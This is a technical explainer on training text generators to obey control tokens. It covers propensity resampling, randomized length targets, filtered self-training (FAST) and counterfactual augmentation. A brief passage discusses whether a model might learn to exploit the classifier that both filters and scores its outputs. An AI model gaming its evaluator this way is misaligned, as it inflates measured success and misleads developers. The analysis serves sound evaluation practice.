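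The gambling example is consistent with this. If success means "a return of exactly 1", conditioning on it raises the success rate from 50% to 83%, but the average return is poor because that definition ignores the size of the losses. Russo treats such a definition as a proxy for the real aim. In his simulation with 100 slot machines, a moderately high threshold for success improved the average payout more than labels that matched the payout exactly. A very high threshold favoured machines with volatile payouts and made the average worse. The top group in *Quark* is also defined by a threshold, so using more, smaller groups carries the same risk if the scorer is noisy.

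Russo's guarantee covers a model that has learned the conditional distribution exactly, and it assumes that success is possible from every starting point, so it doesn't rule out a fine-tuned model that has learned to ignore its reward token. But his identity suggests a check that needs no new outputs or scores. A developer can take the successful outputs already in the training set and compare the model's next-word probabilities on them with and without the "high" token. If the probabilities are nearly the same, the token has almost no effect on the model's predictions.

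## Balancing the training set

A developer can weaken the link between article and headline length without writing new text, by changing how often each example appears in training. If the model writes its outputs during training, the developer can choose every request at random, so that the link never arises.

### Inverse-propensity resampling

To balance their data, Chai and colleagues reused the classifier that predicts the attribute from the input. For each training example, they used the classifier's probability for the example's actual attribute as an estimate of the propensity score p(a|x). They then resampled the training set with replacement, weighting each example by 1/p(a|x), so that rare pairings of input and attribute came up more often.

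In the original data, an article x with attribute a and headline y occurs with frequency p(x) p(a|x) p(y|a,x). The weight cancels the middle factor. If there are K attributes and every kind of article occurs with all of them, the new frequency is

$$q(x,a,y) = p(x)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\cdot p(y \mid a,x).$$

For headlines, K is 2, so every kind of article now has short and long headlines equally often, and the control token saves a full bit on average. The mix of articles doesn't change. The statistics tutorial *Introduction to computational causal inference using reproducible Stata, R, and Python code* describes the same result for treatments. Weighting leaves the data unchanged except that the treatment no longer depends on a person's characteristics.

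The last factor, p(y|a,x), doesn't change either, so an ideal predictor would learn the same thing from both datasets. Resampling can help only because real models have limited data and learn some cues more easily than others. It increases the training loss from ignoring the token.

If 90 of 100 similar articles have long headlines and 10 have short ones, each long headline gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each short one gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. The two groups then have equal total weight, so a single draw picks a given long headline with probability 1/180 and a given short one with probability 1/20.

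The cost is that a few examples now dominate. Kish's effective sample size, which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) describes as the number of units that effectively contribute to a weighted sample, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1}{90\,(1/180)^2 + 10\,(1/20)^2} = 36.$$

So an average over the weighted articles is about as uncertain as an average over 36 equally weighted ones. If a share p of the headlines is short, the effective size is 4p(1 − p) times the original, which is about 4% of the original when 1% of the headlines are short. In a resampled set of 100, each short headline appears about five times, and about 52 of the 90 long ones never appear.

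A milder version uses stabilised weights, p(a)/p(a|x). *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* says statisticians usually prefer these. They make the proportion of long headlines 65% for every kind of article, matching the overall proportion, instead of an even split. The effective size in the example rises to 59, and the token still saves more than 0.9 bits. Chai and colleagues used the plain weights.

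They also computed the propensities with a classifier trained on the same examples. A classifier that has partly memorised which articles had unusual headlines will overestimate the propensities of those headlines. If it gives the ten short headlines a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, their weight is 2 instead of 10, and they make up only about 17% of the resampled set. A developer can avoid this by splitting the data in two and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the other.

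### What resampling achieved

Chai and colleagues tested their classifier on the resampled training sets. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 52% on headlines, from 60% to 18% on meta-reviews and from 45% to 11% on ads, close to random guessing on headlines and ads. But they appear to have reused the classifier they had used to set the weights, so its accuracy was almost bound to fall. A new classifier, trained on the resampled data and tested on unseen articles, might still have found a link.

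The effect on the generating models was small. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for control accuracy. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an output shares with the reference text.

| | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control accuracy, original data | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 76.5 ± 1.9 | 68.1 ± 1.2 |
| Control accuracy, resampled data | 79.0 ± 0.5 | 71.2 ± 6.8 | 70.1 ± 1.4 |
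| ROUGE-1, original data | 32.6 | 21.4 | 27.8 |
| ROUGE-1, resampled data | 32.3 | 21.1 | 27.4 |

The interval for meta-reviews runs from 64.4% to 78.0%, so the drop could be due to chance. The only clear effect of resampling there was much more variation from run to run. For ads, the professional judges saw no gain in control (51.7%, against 52.1% without resampling), and the share of ads with good language fell from 93.5% to 92.4%.

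On the earthquake story, resampling did fix the overlong headline. When asked for a "short" headline, the model trained on the resampled data wrote "Did Los Angeles' earthquake early warning system fail?", which is 54 characters long and just fits the limit.

### The trouble with duplicates

Chai and colleagues suspected that the duplicates were lowering ROUGE. A model trained on the same short headline many times can memorise it together with its article, and can then predict the headline without the control token.

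In the meta-review data, each of the 24 sentences that disagree with the reviewers would have to appear more than 23 times to fill a ninth of the training set. When Chai and colleagues read the outputs, the resampled model seemed good at this rare category, but its language was worse, and one of its "suggestion" sentences repeated itself.

To test their suspicion, they drew 10,000 headlines with the same weights but without replacement. A model trained on this set reached 74.2% control accuracy, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on 10,000 headlines drawn uniformly, with no significant difference in ROUGE. This 2.3-point gain is larger than the 1.0-point gain from resampling the full set. Duplicates in the resampled full set may explain the difference, but balancing might also help more when data are scarce.

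Ordinary training on all 88,596 headlines reached 78.0%, almost four points more than training on the balanced 10,000, so this result is not a reason to discard data. Classifiers can behave differently. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning a pretrained model on a small balanced dataset can make it much more robust than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one. Perhaps a model needs more examples to learn to write good headlines than to learn to classify texts.

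Reweighting, which multiplies the loss on rare examples instead of repeating them, avoids literal copies but doesn't prevent memorisation either. Reweighting and resampling are equivalent on average, but An, Ying and Zhu found that resampling works better when each update uses only a few examples (*Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, 2020). Chai and colleagues chose resampling for this reason.

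LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared repeating and reweighting rare examples with discarding surplus ones, using classifiers of photographs and online comments. They balanced the classes and measured accuracy in the group where each classifier did worst. On the two most unbalanced datasets, repeating and reweighting both helped less and less as training went on, until the classifiers did no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the classifiers overfitted to the few rare examples. They trained the classifiers for longer than usual, and well-tuned early stopping seemed to reduce the problem. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) likewise finds that reweighting works only if the developer stops training at the right time.

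Discarding examples worked better on those two datasets but made results worse on a third, a set of bird photographs. Most of its land birds appear against land, and a few against water. Cutting the number of land birds by a factor of 3.31, to match the number of water birds, left even fewer photographs of land birds against water.

A developer training a headline model could make the same mistake by cutting the long headlines from 57,351 to 31,245. This would give the two tokens equal numbers of examples, but it would also remove almost half of the long headlines for "petfinder" articles, which are the examples the model most needs. Propensity weights avoid this because they balance the lengths within each kind of article.

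LaBonte and colleagues also tried a compromise: discarding some of the surplus and then sampling the rest evenly. With the 100 articles, a developer might keep all 10 short headlines and 30 of the long ones. Each short headline would then come up three times as often as a long one, instead of nine times. The compromise beat the other methods on two of the three datasets. On the third, discarding the whole surplus was still best.

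### Rotating the common examples

Discarding examples wastes less data if the developer discards different ones on each pass. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, tried something similar for natural-language inference, where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, every pair with "nobody is" in the second sentence is labeled a contradiction. A model given only the second sentence was right 61.6% of the time, while guessing among the three equally common answers would be right about a third of the time.

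Román Jaimes built a balanced set of 29,262 examples. Half came from the original data. The other half had the same second sentences, but a language model edited the first sentences so that the right answer changed. In this set, "Nobody is" indicated a contradiction only half the time. Dynamic balanced sampling combines this fixed set with an equal number of original examples, newly drawn for each pass.

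| Training | Both versions of a pair right | Accuracy on ordinary test data |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 63.5% | 89.4% |
| Then the balanced set alone | 81.0% | 84.1% |
| Then the balanced set and rotating original data | 81.0% | 88.4% |

Mixing in original data kept the full gain and recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the training set didn't have to be perfectly balanced. But no run used a fixed sample of original data, so the experiment can't show that rotating the sample mattered. Some of the accuracy lost with the balanced set alone may also be because only a sixth of its answers are "neither", compared with about a third in the original data.

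A developer could adapt this to headlines by training on all ten short ones in every pass, along with a new random ten of the 90 long ones. After nine passes, the model would have trained on about 59 different long headlines instead of the same ten. The short headlines would still be the same ten, and over an equal number of training steps, each would appear as often as it would with resampling.

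### Missing pairs and wrong labels

Reweighting cannot add a pairing that the data lack. If every "petfinder" article has a short headline, each has a propensity of 1 and a weight of 1, and there are no examples with long headlines to repeat. Kinds of articles that occur with both headline lengths have an average weight of 2, so resampling halves the share of "petfinder" articles relative to them. However, a "petfinder" article still perfectly predicts the length of its headline.

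Resampling also draws wrong labels more often, without increasing the fraction of rare labels that are correct. The weight depends only on the article and its label, so in the earlier example the share of headlines tagged "short" that are actually short would stay at 32%.

### Choosing the request at random

A developer can avoid both the correlation and the missing pairs by choosing a token at random for each input and then obtaining an output that fits it. This is equivalent to assigning the forum icons by coin flip. Because the developer sets the propensities, there is no need to estimate them with a classifier.

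The developer has to draw each token at random first, then obtain a headline that matches it. If the developer attached random tokens to existing headlines, the tokens would carry no information about the headlines, and the best predictor would ignore them. Changing each token to match its headline would make the tokens correlate with the articles again. The students who wrote headlines for the PENS test set produced something close to what the developer needs, but commissioning a whole training set this way would be expensive.

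In reinforcement learning, the model writes the outputs itself. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used this to control how long a model reasons. They started from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40,000 mathematics problems. For each problem they drew a length n uniformly between 100 and 4,000 tokens of text and added the instruction "Think for n tokens." The reward for an output of length n_y was

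$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,|n - n_y|.$$

A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and missing the target length by 1,000 tokens reduces the reward by 0.3. Even if the model ignores the target at first, its answers vary in length by chance. GRPO compares several answers to the same problem with the same target, and among equally correct answers, the one closest to the target earns the most. Since easy problems get long targets as often as hard ones do, the model can't earn a good reward by guessing the length from the problem.

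Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model for 700 steps, then requested answers of four lengths between 512 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics, the mean error was about 3%. But this figure compares the average length with the target, so answers that are too long offset those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, in which misses don't cancel, was 18%.

| Questions | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error, longer training | Root-mean-square error, longer training |
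|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The model followed length requests less closely on types of questions that weren't in its training set. The largest errors occurred mainly when it was given long budgets for general-knowledge questions, which rarely need long reasoning. Randomizing the requested length removes its correlation with the question only for the training inputs, so the question may still have influenced the length on other inputs. The longer training reduced these errors a good deal, even though it used only mathematics.

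L1 was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without length requests, and the longer training seemed to lower accuracy slightly at high budgets. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using the same rewards at a larger scale, with budgets drawn from five fixed values between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens to speed up learning. After about 300 steps, its developers switched to L1's other reward, which treats the user's budget as a maximum and lets the model stop early, so the length can again depend on the problem.

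In *CODA*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop the user's budget because, they argue, one set too low hurts accuracy, one set too high wastes computation, and the right amount depends on the problem. Their reward favours shorter answers to problems the model usually solves, and longer correct answers to problems it rarely solves. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the average length by 16% compared with ordinary GRPO, at almost the same accuracy (65.6% against 65.5%). Like the faulty headline model, this model infers the length from the input, but its developers intend it to, and the user has not requested a length that it could override.

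## Generating the missing outputs and filtering them

If a kind of article has only short headlines in the data, resampling can't supply a long one. A person could write it, but generating it with the model costs less. Chai and colleagues call their version of this feedback-aware self-training, or FAST. A first model generates the missing outputs, a filter removes those that don't match their control tokens, and a second round of training uses the remaining outputs along with the original data.

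### The procedure and its results

FAST has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model with control tokens in the ordinary way.
2. For every training input, have this model write one output for each token except the one that matches the reference output. An article with a long published headline gets one new short headline. A meta-review, which has nine possible tokens, gets eight new sentences.
3. Detect the attribute of each new output and discard the output if its attribute differs from the token.
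4. Add the remaining outputs to the original data and train again.

Step 3 addresses outputs like the 62-character headline about the earthquake app, which the first model produced for the request "short". After FAST, the model responded to the same request with "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail? Not quite", which is 49 characters long and also gives the reader the answer.

Control accuracy rose from 78.0% to 82.5% on headlines, from 76.5% to 87.1% on meta-reviews and from 68.1% to 80.5% on ads. These gains are much larger than the variation between training runs, and resampling had raised accuracy by at most two points. ROUGE-1 stayed level on headlines and rose slightly on the other two tasks. The gain on headlines is the smallest but the easiest to trust, because character counts are exact.

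Chai and colleagues split control accuracy into matched and mismatched requests only for the ordinary model, so we don't know how far FAST closed the gap between them. FAST also enlarges the training set, by about 55,000 headlines in one case and by an average of six sentences per original sentence in another, so some of the improvement may come from having more training data rather than from covering the missing tokens. The comparisons don't include a model trained on equally many filtered outputs for the tokens each input already had, which would separate the two effects.

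Training takes longer with this procedure. On the ads, it took 85 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 30 for ordinary training. The finished model is no slower to use.

### When the filter also does the scoring

For ads, the same classifier labelled the training set, filtered the generated ads, and scored the final model. If it mislabels some kind of ad as "price", the filter keeps those ads, the second model learns to write more of them, and the scoring counts them as correct.

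The professional judges, whose ratings are independent of the classifier, put 52.1% of the ordinary model's ads in the requested category and 58.4% of the FAST model's. That gain of 6.3 points is about half the headline gain of 12.4 points, which the classifier measured. Each of the judges' figures has a margin of 2.3 points, so FAST's true improvement in control by their standard is probably between 3 and 10 points.

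It is tempting to conclude that the other half of the gain came from fooling the classifier. The figures don't require that. Suppose that judges agree with the classifier equally often before and after FAST, placing a share u of the ads it accepts, and a share v of the ads it rejects, in the requested category. Then

$$0.681u + 0.319v = 0.521, \qquad 0.805u + 0.195v = 0.584,$$

which gives u ≈ 0.68 and v ≈ 0.18. Both values are plausible for a classifier with a macro-F1 of 70%. At these rates, ten extra ads that pass the classifier include only about five extra ads that satisfy a judge, even if the model has learned nothing about the classifier's weaknesses. Ordinary disagreement between judges and classifier is therefore enough to halve the gain.

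If the model had learned to exploit the classifier, the judges would agree with the classifier on a smaller share of the accepted ads after FAST than before. Chai and colleagues report only the totals, so nobody can check this from their figures. A developer who has human judgements can compute that share. With little extra effort, the developer can also use one classifier for filtering and a separately trained one for scoring.

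The meta-review result deserves similar caution. There too, the same classifier filtered the sentences and scored the model, and no judges checked the outcome.

### What the filter contributes

Chai and colleagues also ran the procedure without step 3, and with weaker classifiers in step 3. The table compares control accuracy.

| | Headlines | Meta-reviews | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
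| FAST | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |
| FAST with a weaker classifier as filter | – | 86.1% | 76.6% |
| FAST without a filter | 73% | about 80% | about 68.5% |
| Share of generated outputs removed by the filter | 38% | 25% | 40% |

Without the filter, accuracy fell by 9, 7 and 12 points. On headlines, it was lower than the ordinary model's. On ads, the whole gain disappeared, and on meta-reviews, about a third of it remained.

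Step 2 asks only for attributes that the reference output doesn't have, so the outputs the filter removed are failures on mismatched requests. The discard rate should therefore be close to the ordinary model's failure rate on such requests in testing. The discard and failure rates were close, at 38% and 36% for headlines, 25% and 25% for meta-reviews, and 40% and 35% for ads. A developer who runs FAST therefore gets an estimate of the failure rate on mismatched requests without a separate experiment.

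Without filtering, self-training adds those failures to the training data. If 38% of the generated headlines have the wrong length, about 19% of the combined training set contradicts its tokens, whereas the original headline labels contained no errors. The second model then learns that "short" sometimes precedes a long headline, mostly for articles where the first model ignored the token.

This explains why unfiltered training doesn't help, but not fully why it does harm. A model that imitated the combined data perfectly would obey the token at least as often as the first model did, because the published headlines are still correct. One possible reason is that a model's own headlines are more predictable than a journalist's. Chai and colleagues generate with beam search, which looks for the most probable output, so it could choose a predictable headline of the wrong length over many varied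 ones of the right length.

Back-translation did well without a filter. Chai and colleagues suggest that their method needs one because its correlation is less severe. A simpler explanation is that back-translation keeps human-written text as the output, so the control token is correct from the start.

The weaker filters were classifiers that look only at which words occur. Their macro-F1 was 66% instead of 79% on meta-reviews, and 58% instead of 70% on ads. The resulting models' control accuracy was 1.0 point lower on meta-reviews and 3.9 points lower on ads, but still well above ordinary training and much higher than with no filter.

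The number of categories may help explain this. Suppose that 60% of generated outputs fit their token, and that a classifier is right 60% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other categories. With nine categories, it accepts 60% of the good outputs but only 5% of the bad ones, because a bad output passes only if it is misclassified as the requested category. About 95% of the outputs that pass are correct. With two categories, the same classifier would accept 40% of the bad outputs, and only 69% of those that pass would be correct. Real classifiers confuse some categories much more than others, so the 95% figure is optimistic. Still, a developer with only two attribute values needs a more accurate filter than one with nine.

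When Chai and colleagues filtered with a weaker classifier but still scored the models with the strong one, control accuracy on the ads rose by 8.5 points, about two-thirds of the gain when the same classifier did both. This is some evidence that the model didn't merely learn its filter's mistakes, but it isn't conclusive because the strong classifier had also labelled the original ads.

### The correlation that filtering leaves

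The filter keeps only the outputs that match the control token, and the first model produces the fewest of these where it relies most on the input rather than the token. For example, suppose a dataset has two kinds of article, with 100 of each, and all the published headlines are long. The first model is asked to write a short headline for every article. It produces one for 90 articles of the first kind and 40 of the second, and the filter removes the rest. Short headlines then make up 90 of 190 headlines (47%) for the first kind and 40 of 140 (29%) for the second.

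If a share π of published headlines is short, and the first model obeys "short" with probability s and "long" with probability l, the share of short headlines after FAST is

$$\frac{\pi + (1-\pi)s}{1 + (1-\pi)s + \pi l}.$$

It equals one half for every kind of article only if the model always obeys. If the model never writes a short headline for some kind of article, FAST adds nothing there, so the gap in the data remains.

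In the example, neither kind of article had any short headlines at first, so knowing the kind revealed nothing about headline length. After filtering, it reveals about 0.03 bits, so the filter has created a small correlation. The token, which at first added no information about length, now adds 0.94 bits on average. By this measure, the correlation is minor compared with the problem the filter fixed.

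The shortage of examples is more serious. The second kind of article has fewer than half as many short headlines to learn from as the first, although the model needs more training on that kind. The headlines that pass the filter may also be unrepresentative, because they could come mainly from stories that are easy to compress, and because a model that tends to write too much will produce many headlines just under the limit.

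A developer could sample several headlines for each request and keep one that passes. If each attempt at the second kind had an independent 40% chance of passing, at least one of four would pass for 87% of the articles, which would bring the share of short headlines to 47%. In practice, some articles would probably fail every time. Propensity weights could then even out the remaining difference between the two kinds.

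Chai and colleagues checked how well a classifier could predict the attribute from the input after FAST. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 59% on headlines, from 60% to 15% on meta-reviews and from 45% to 24% on ads. They take this as evidence that the correlation had weakened.

For headlines, most of the fall is arithmetic. They appear to have tested the same classifier again, and it sees only the article, so it gives the same answer each time an article appears. An article that now occurs once with a short headline and once with a long one gives it exactly one right answer out of two. About 62% of the articles gained a second headline. Had the filter discarded headlines at random, the classifier's accuracy would have been

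$$\frac{0.62 \times 1 + 0.38 \times 0.80}{1.62} \approx 57\%,$$

whatever the articles had in common. The check therefore confirms that many articles now have headlines of both lengths, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't measure how well the kind of article predicts the length.

The two extra points imply that the filter removed headlines more often when the article was a good predictor of their length, as the example with two kinds of article would suggest. To reach 59%, the classifier must have been right about roughly 88% of the articles whose generated headline failed the filter and about 75% of the others. These percentages are approximate because the calculation uses rounded figures.

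As with resampling, a new classifier tested on unseen articles would be a better check, if the developer looks at its probabilities rather than its accuracy. In the example, most headlines are long for both kinds of article, so the best classifier would always answer "long". Its accuracy would be no higher than that of a guess made without seeing the article, even though a short headline is much more likely for the first kind than for the second.

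### Requests that the input can't support

FAST generates an output for every control token, even when the request makes no sense, and its filter checks whether the output has the requested attribute but not whether it is factually correct. An invented sentence about a rebuttal therefore passes the filter and becomes a training example. Chai and colleagues propose adding a filter to remove unfaithful text.

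The advertising categories were designed to suit any web page, and the problem hardly appeared there. The judges compared each ad with its page, looking for false claims such as free shipping that the page didn't offer. They rated 99.4% of the ordinary model's ads as factual and 99.2% of the FAST model's, a difference that chance could explain. Nobody made a similar check of the meta-reviews.

The opposite problem arises when a request is reasonable but the first model can't fulfil it. The training set has only 24 sentences in which the senior reviewer disagrees with the others, and in the example Chai and colleagues give, the FAST model still failed to write such a sentence. A first model that has barely seen a category produces few usable examples of it, so this method may add the fewest outputs to the categories that need them most. Chai and colleagues expect similar trouble when the task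 is very different from the model's pretraining data, because the generated outputs may be poor in ways that the filter doesn't detect.

### How good the generated outputs must be

Reweighting uses only real examples, while generation adds artificial ones that may be wrong. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches for text classifiers. In its main example, a classifier predicts a patient's condition from clinical notes. Some caregivers see certain conditions more often than other caregivers do, so the classifier can learn to recognise a caregiver's style instead of the condition. The paper's method, CATO, generates the note each other caregiver would have written about the same patient and keeps the diagnosis.

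Imitating a style carelessly can introduce false information. If a caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it, a model that copies her style may insert invented readings into other patients' notes. To prevent this, CATO matches patients with similar medications and test results before it generates a note. Similarly, an ad model that has to write a "price" ad for a page with no prices may invent one.

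In theory, the choice depends on how much data there is and how accurate the generated notes are. For reweighting, the error on balanced data can exceed the weighted training error by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d_2\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{d_\infty\log(1/\delta)}{N},$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here N is the number of examples, and d₂ and d∞ grow as the link between caregiver and diagnosis gets stronger. Dividing N by d₂ has much the same effect as the loss of effective sample size in resampling. For generated notes from K caregivers, the corresponding limit is

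$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_c d_1(\hat P_c, P_c) + \lambda.$$

The distance d₁ compares the notes generated for caregiver c with the notes c would really write, and λ is the extra error from choosing the classifier that is best for the generated notes rather than the real ones. A strong correlation no longer inflates the first term. But collecting more data doesn't shrink the other two, so inaccurate notes keep the formula's limit on the error above a certain level. Since both expressions are only upper limits, we can't use them to tell which method works better on a given dataset.

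Feder and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they could compute the exact counterfactual and then corrupt it by moving the misleading part of each example only a fraction of the way to its correct position. Generated examples became less useful as the corruption and the correlation grew, but they still beat reweighting when the average move was a fifth of the correct distance, and did worse than reweighting only when the corruption was stronger.

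The corruption in this test was mild, since the change always went in the right direction. It resembles asking for a short headline and getting one with 62 characters instead of 86, rather than getting one that is false.

Their experiment with restaurant reviews shows that generated text can also lower accuracy. They selected the training reviews so that mentions of food correlated with the restaurant's rating, but the test reviews had no such correlation. Accuracy was 64% with the original data, 68% with reweighting and 75% with CATO. When they prompted a language model for more reviews without matching, accuracy fell to 62%. On data without the artificial correlation, those extra reviews lowered accuracy from 85% to 80%, while CATO lowered it by one point.

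Other experiments suggest that classifiers are surprisingly tolerant of bad examples. To reverse the sentiment of a film review, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, picked out the words for its main concepts, such as "movie" or "plot devices", and had a language model trained on reviews of the opposite sentiment write a sentence that included them. In a hand check of 50 examples, only about half of those from one version of the method changed the sentiment.

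Training on that version still raised accuracy from 86.9% to 90.9% on reviews that experts had edited to reverse their meaning, and from 90.4% to 92.2% on Amazon product reviews. Many of the failures may have been neutral or unclear rather than plainly wrong, which would make their labels less damaging. But Howard and colleagues didn't consider the examples reliable enough for a test set.

They also varied how closely the new review had to follow the old one. Closer versions worked better on most tests, and dropping the required words made results worse on all but one. But automatic methods that changed only a word or two did worse overall and often produced awkward sentences. The best examples kept the subject and rewrote the rest. A FAST headline is similarly constrained because it must come from the same article as the published one.

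In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared adding generated texts with discarding surplus data. In their training sets, concepts such as food or music were often correlated with a positive or negative label. They had ChatGPT add the concept to texts that lacked it, without changing the sentiment. For example, ChatGPT added a sentence about a small café with limited choices to a disappointed review of a zoo.

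The bias measure takes the difference in accuracy between texts with and without the concept, and compares that difference for positive and negative labels. Averaged over eight concepts, the bias fell from 4.90 points to 2.74 with the generated texts, and to 3.43 when examples were discarded until the labels were balanced. The generated texts also slightly raised accuracy on texts with the concept, from 79.2% to 80.4%, while discarding examples lowered it for half of the concepts. The improvement was uneven, and the bias for "style" in shoe reviews only fell from 11.6 to 9.2.

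All of these models learn to output a label, and the generated text is only their input, so an odd sentence does little harm if its label is right. In FAST, the model learns to write the generated text itself, so it can copy any flaw that the filter misses. The drop of 9 points without a filter suggests that the classifiers' tolerance for flawed text doesn't carry over to headlines.

### Several attributes at once

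When control tokens cover two or more properties, the tokens can correlate with each other as well as with the input. If most business news in the training set is negative, a model may write negative text for the topic "business" even when the user asks for positive text.

Generating every missing output soon takes a lot of computation when control attributes are combined. Two headline lengths and nine advertising strategies make 18 combinations, so each input with one reference output lacks 17. Fewer outputs also pass the filter, because each must match both attributes. If 60% have the right length and 60% have the right strategy, and the two are independent, only 36% have both.

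*Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAGIC, a method that represents the missing examples as vectors instead of writing them as text. MAGIC encodes each training sentence as the sum of a topic vector and a sentiment vector. To represent a positive version of a negative business story, it keeps the story's topic vector and adds the sentiment vector from a positive story. Further training objectives separate topic from sentiment, so that swapping the sentiment doesn't change the topic. The combined vector then steers GPT-2 medium, a small language model whose weights stay fixed.

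Liu and colleagues tested control over topic, sentiment and non-toxicity, using news data in which every topic had seven negative sentences for every three positive ones. MAGIC averaged 92.6%, almost the same as on balanced data (92.9%), while the next best method fell from 92.2% to 86.2%. Most of the other methods also did worse on the imbalanced data, mainly when asked for positive text, which was rarer.

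Only part of this robustness came from the counterfactual vectors. Removing them from training lowered the score from 92.6% to 90.5%, and removing resampling as well lowered it to 88.5%. The score fell more, to 86.9%, without a separate step that builds vectors for the requested combination at generation time. MAGIC's text was also less predictable to a language model than that of most competing methods, which usually indicates lower fluency. The news data had no sentiment labels, so the method used another classifier to supply them, and some may be wrong.

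### When the instruction changes the right answer

In the methods described so far, someone or something has to write the missing output. For classification tasks, a developer can sometimes derive it from a rule instead. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called Focus Instruction Tuning (FIT). The instruction names a feature of the input that the model should use or ignore, and the target answer changes accordingly.

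One of their tasks is natural-language inference, with sentence pairs from three genres: government, fiction and travel. The developer assigns one of the three possible answers to each genre. Suppose that "contradiction" goes with government texts, and that the second sentence of a government pair actually follows from the first. If the instruction is to focus on the logical relation, or to ignore the genre, the target is the true answer. If the instruction is to focus on the genre, the target is "contradiction". With y for the true answer and yₛ for the answer assigned to the genre, the rule is

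$$y_{\text{focus}} = \begin{cases} y_s & \text{if the instruction says to focus on the genre,} \\ y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The same pair of sentences can thus occur with two different answers, and only the instruction determines which one is right. Lamb and colleagues made the genre's answer match the true answer in exactly a third of the training examples, the rate expected by chance. In the other two-thirds, a model that ignores the instruction can't determine the target. If half of the instructions specified the genre's answer and half the true answer, the instruction would add about 0.67 bits of information about the target on average. The data are balanced by construction, so there is no generated text to filter.

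They fine-tuned three open models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models followed the instructions with high accuracy, even when the answer associated with the genre matched the true answer much more or less often than in training. With genres absent from training, they still answered the logical question correctly more than 80% of the time. When told to focus on a new genre, they changed their predictions, but they couldn't give the right answer because training hadn't paired that genre with one.

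The comparison model was trained on the same inputs and targets, but without the instructions. It could only guess which answer an instruction would have called for, so its poor results confirm that the task requires the instruction, but they don't show that FIT beats a strong baseline. FIT also did much better than a baseline given the instruction and four worked examples in its prompt.

A second test used questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. In one, a man and a woman attend a job interview, and the model has to say who asked a technical question. A model told to ignore gender should answer from the description of the interview. Models trained with FIT on six types of bias, such as gender and ethnicity, did about as well on three types left out of training. This suggests the models had learned something general about the words "focus" and "ignore". Rewording the instructions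 made little difference. The same training teaches a model to give the stereotyped answer on request, and Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse it.

A headline model can't use the rule directly, because no formula turns a long headline into a short one. Lamb and colleagues made a first attempt at free text by removing the answer options from the stereotype questions. They report that the models still followed the instructions, as judged by another language model. But those answers are short, and the correct ones are known. FIT also requires the developer to identify the misleading features in advance, and it did worse on a test where several features overlapped. Features would usually overlap in news articles too, because the outlet, subject and style tend to go together.

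## Changing the label while keeping the output

When an output doesn't match its control token, a developer can discard the output, as FAST does, or keep it and change the token. Changing the token takes almost no effort. It strengthens the link between tokens and outputs if the new token describes the output, but it trains the model to ignore the token if the two contradict each other.

### The same edit can correct or contradict

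Both headlines in this table come from models that had to write a "short" headline, of at most 55 characters, about the earthquake-warning app.

| Headline | Characters | Token in training | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did Los Angeles' ShakeAlertLA app fail to warn of earthquakes?" | 62 | "short", as requested | A long headline can follow "short" |
| The same headline | 62 | "long", changed afterwards | A long headline follows "long" |
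| "Did Los Angeles' earthquake early warning system fail?" | 54 | "short", as requested | A short headline follows "short" |
| The same headline | 54 | "long", changed afterwards | A short headline can follow "long" |

Replacing "short" with "long" corrects the label for the 62-character headline but mislabels the 54-character one, so the developer has to check each output before changing its token.

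Suppose that every kind of article gets short and long headlines equally often, and that a share e of the tokens is wrong at random. The token then saves

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits per headline. That is 1 bit if every token is right, 0.53 bits if 10% are wrong, and nothing if half are wrong. If every token is wrong, the saving is a full bit again, because the model can learn that "short" means long. A model learns to ignore a token when the labels are inconsistent, not when they are consistently reversed.

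Correcting a label can't add a missing example. Relabeling the 62-character headline as "long" removes a false example, but the article still has no short headline, and only a new output can provide one.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

A developer can also use a correct label to keep a model from picking up a habit. Suppose a publisher has a set of headlines that are well written but too long, and it wants a model to learn their style but not their length. It could put the instruction "Write a long headline" before every article in training, then leave it out when the model is in use. Ideally, the model learns to use the style in every headline but to write long ones only when instructed.

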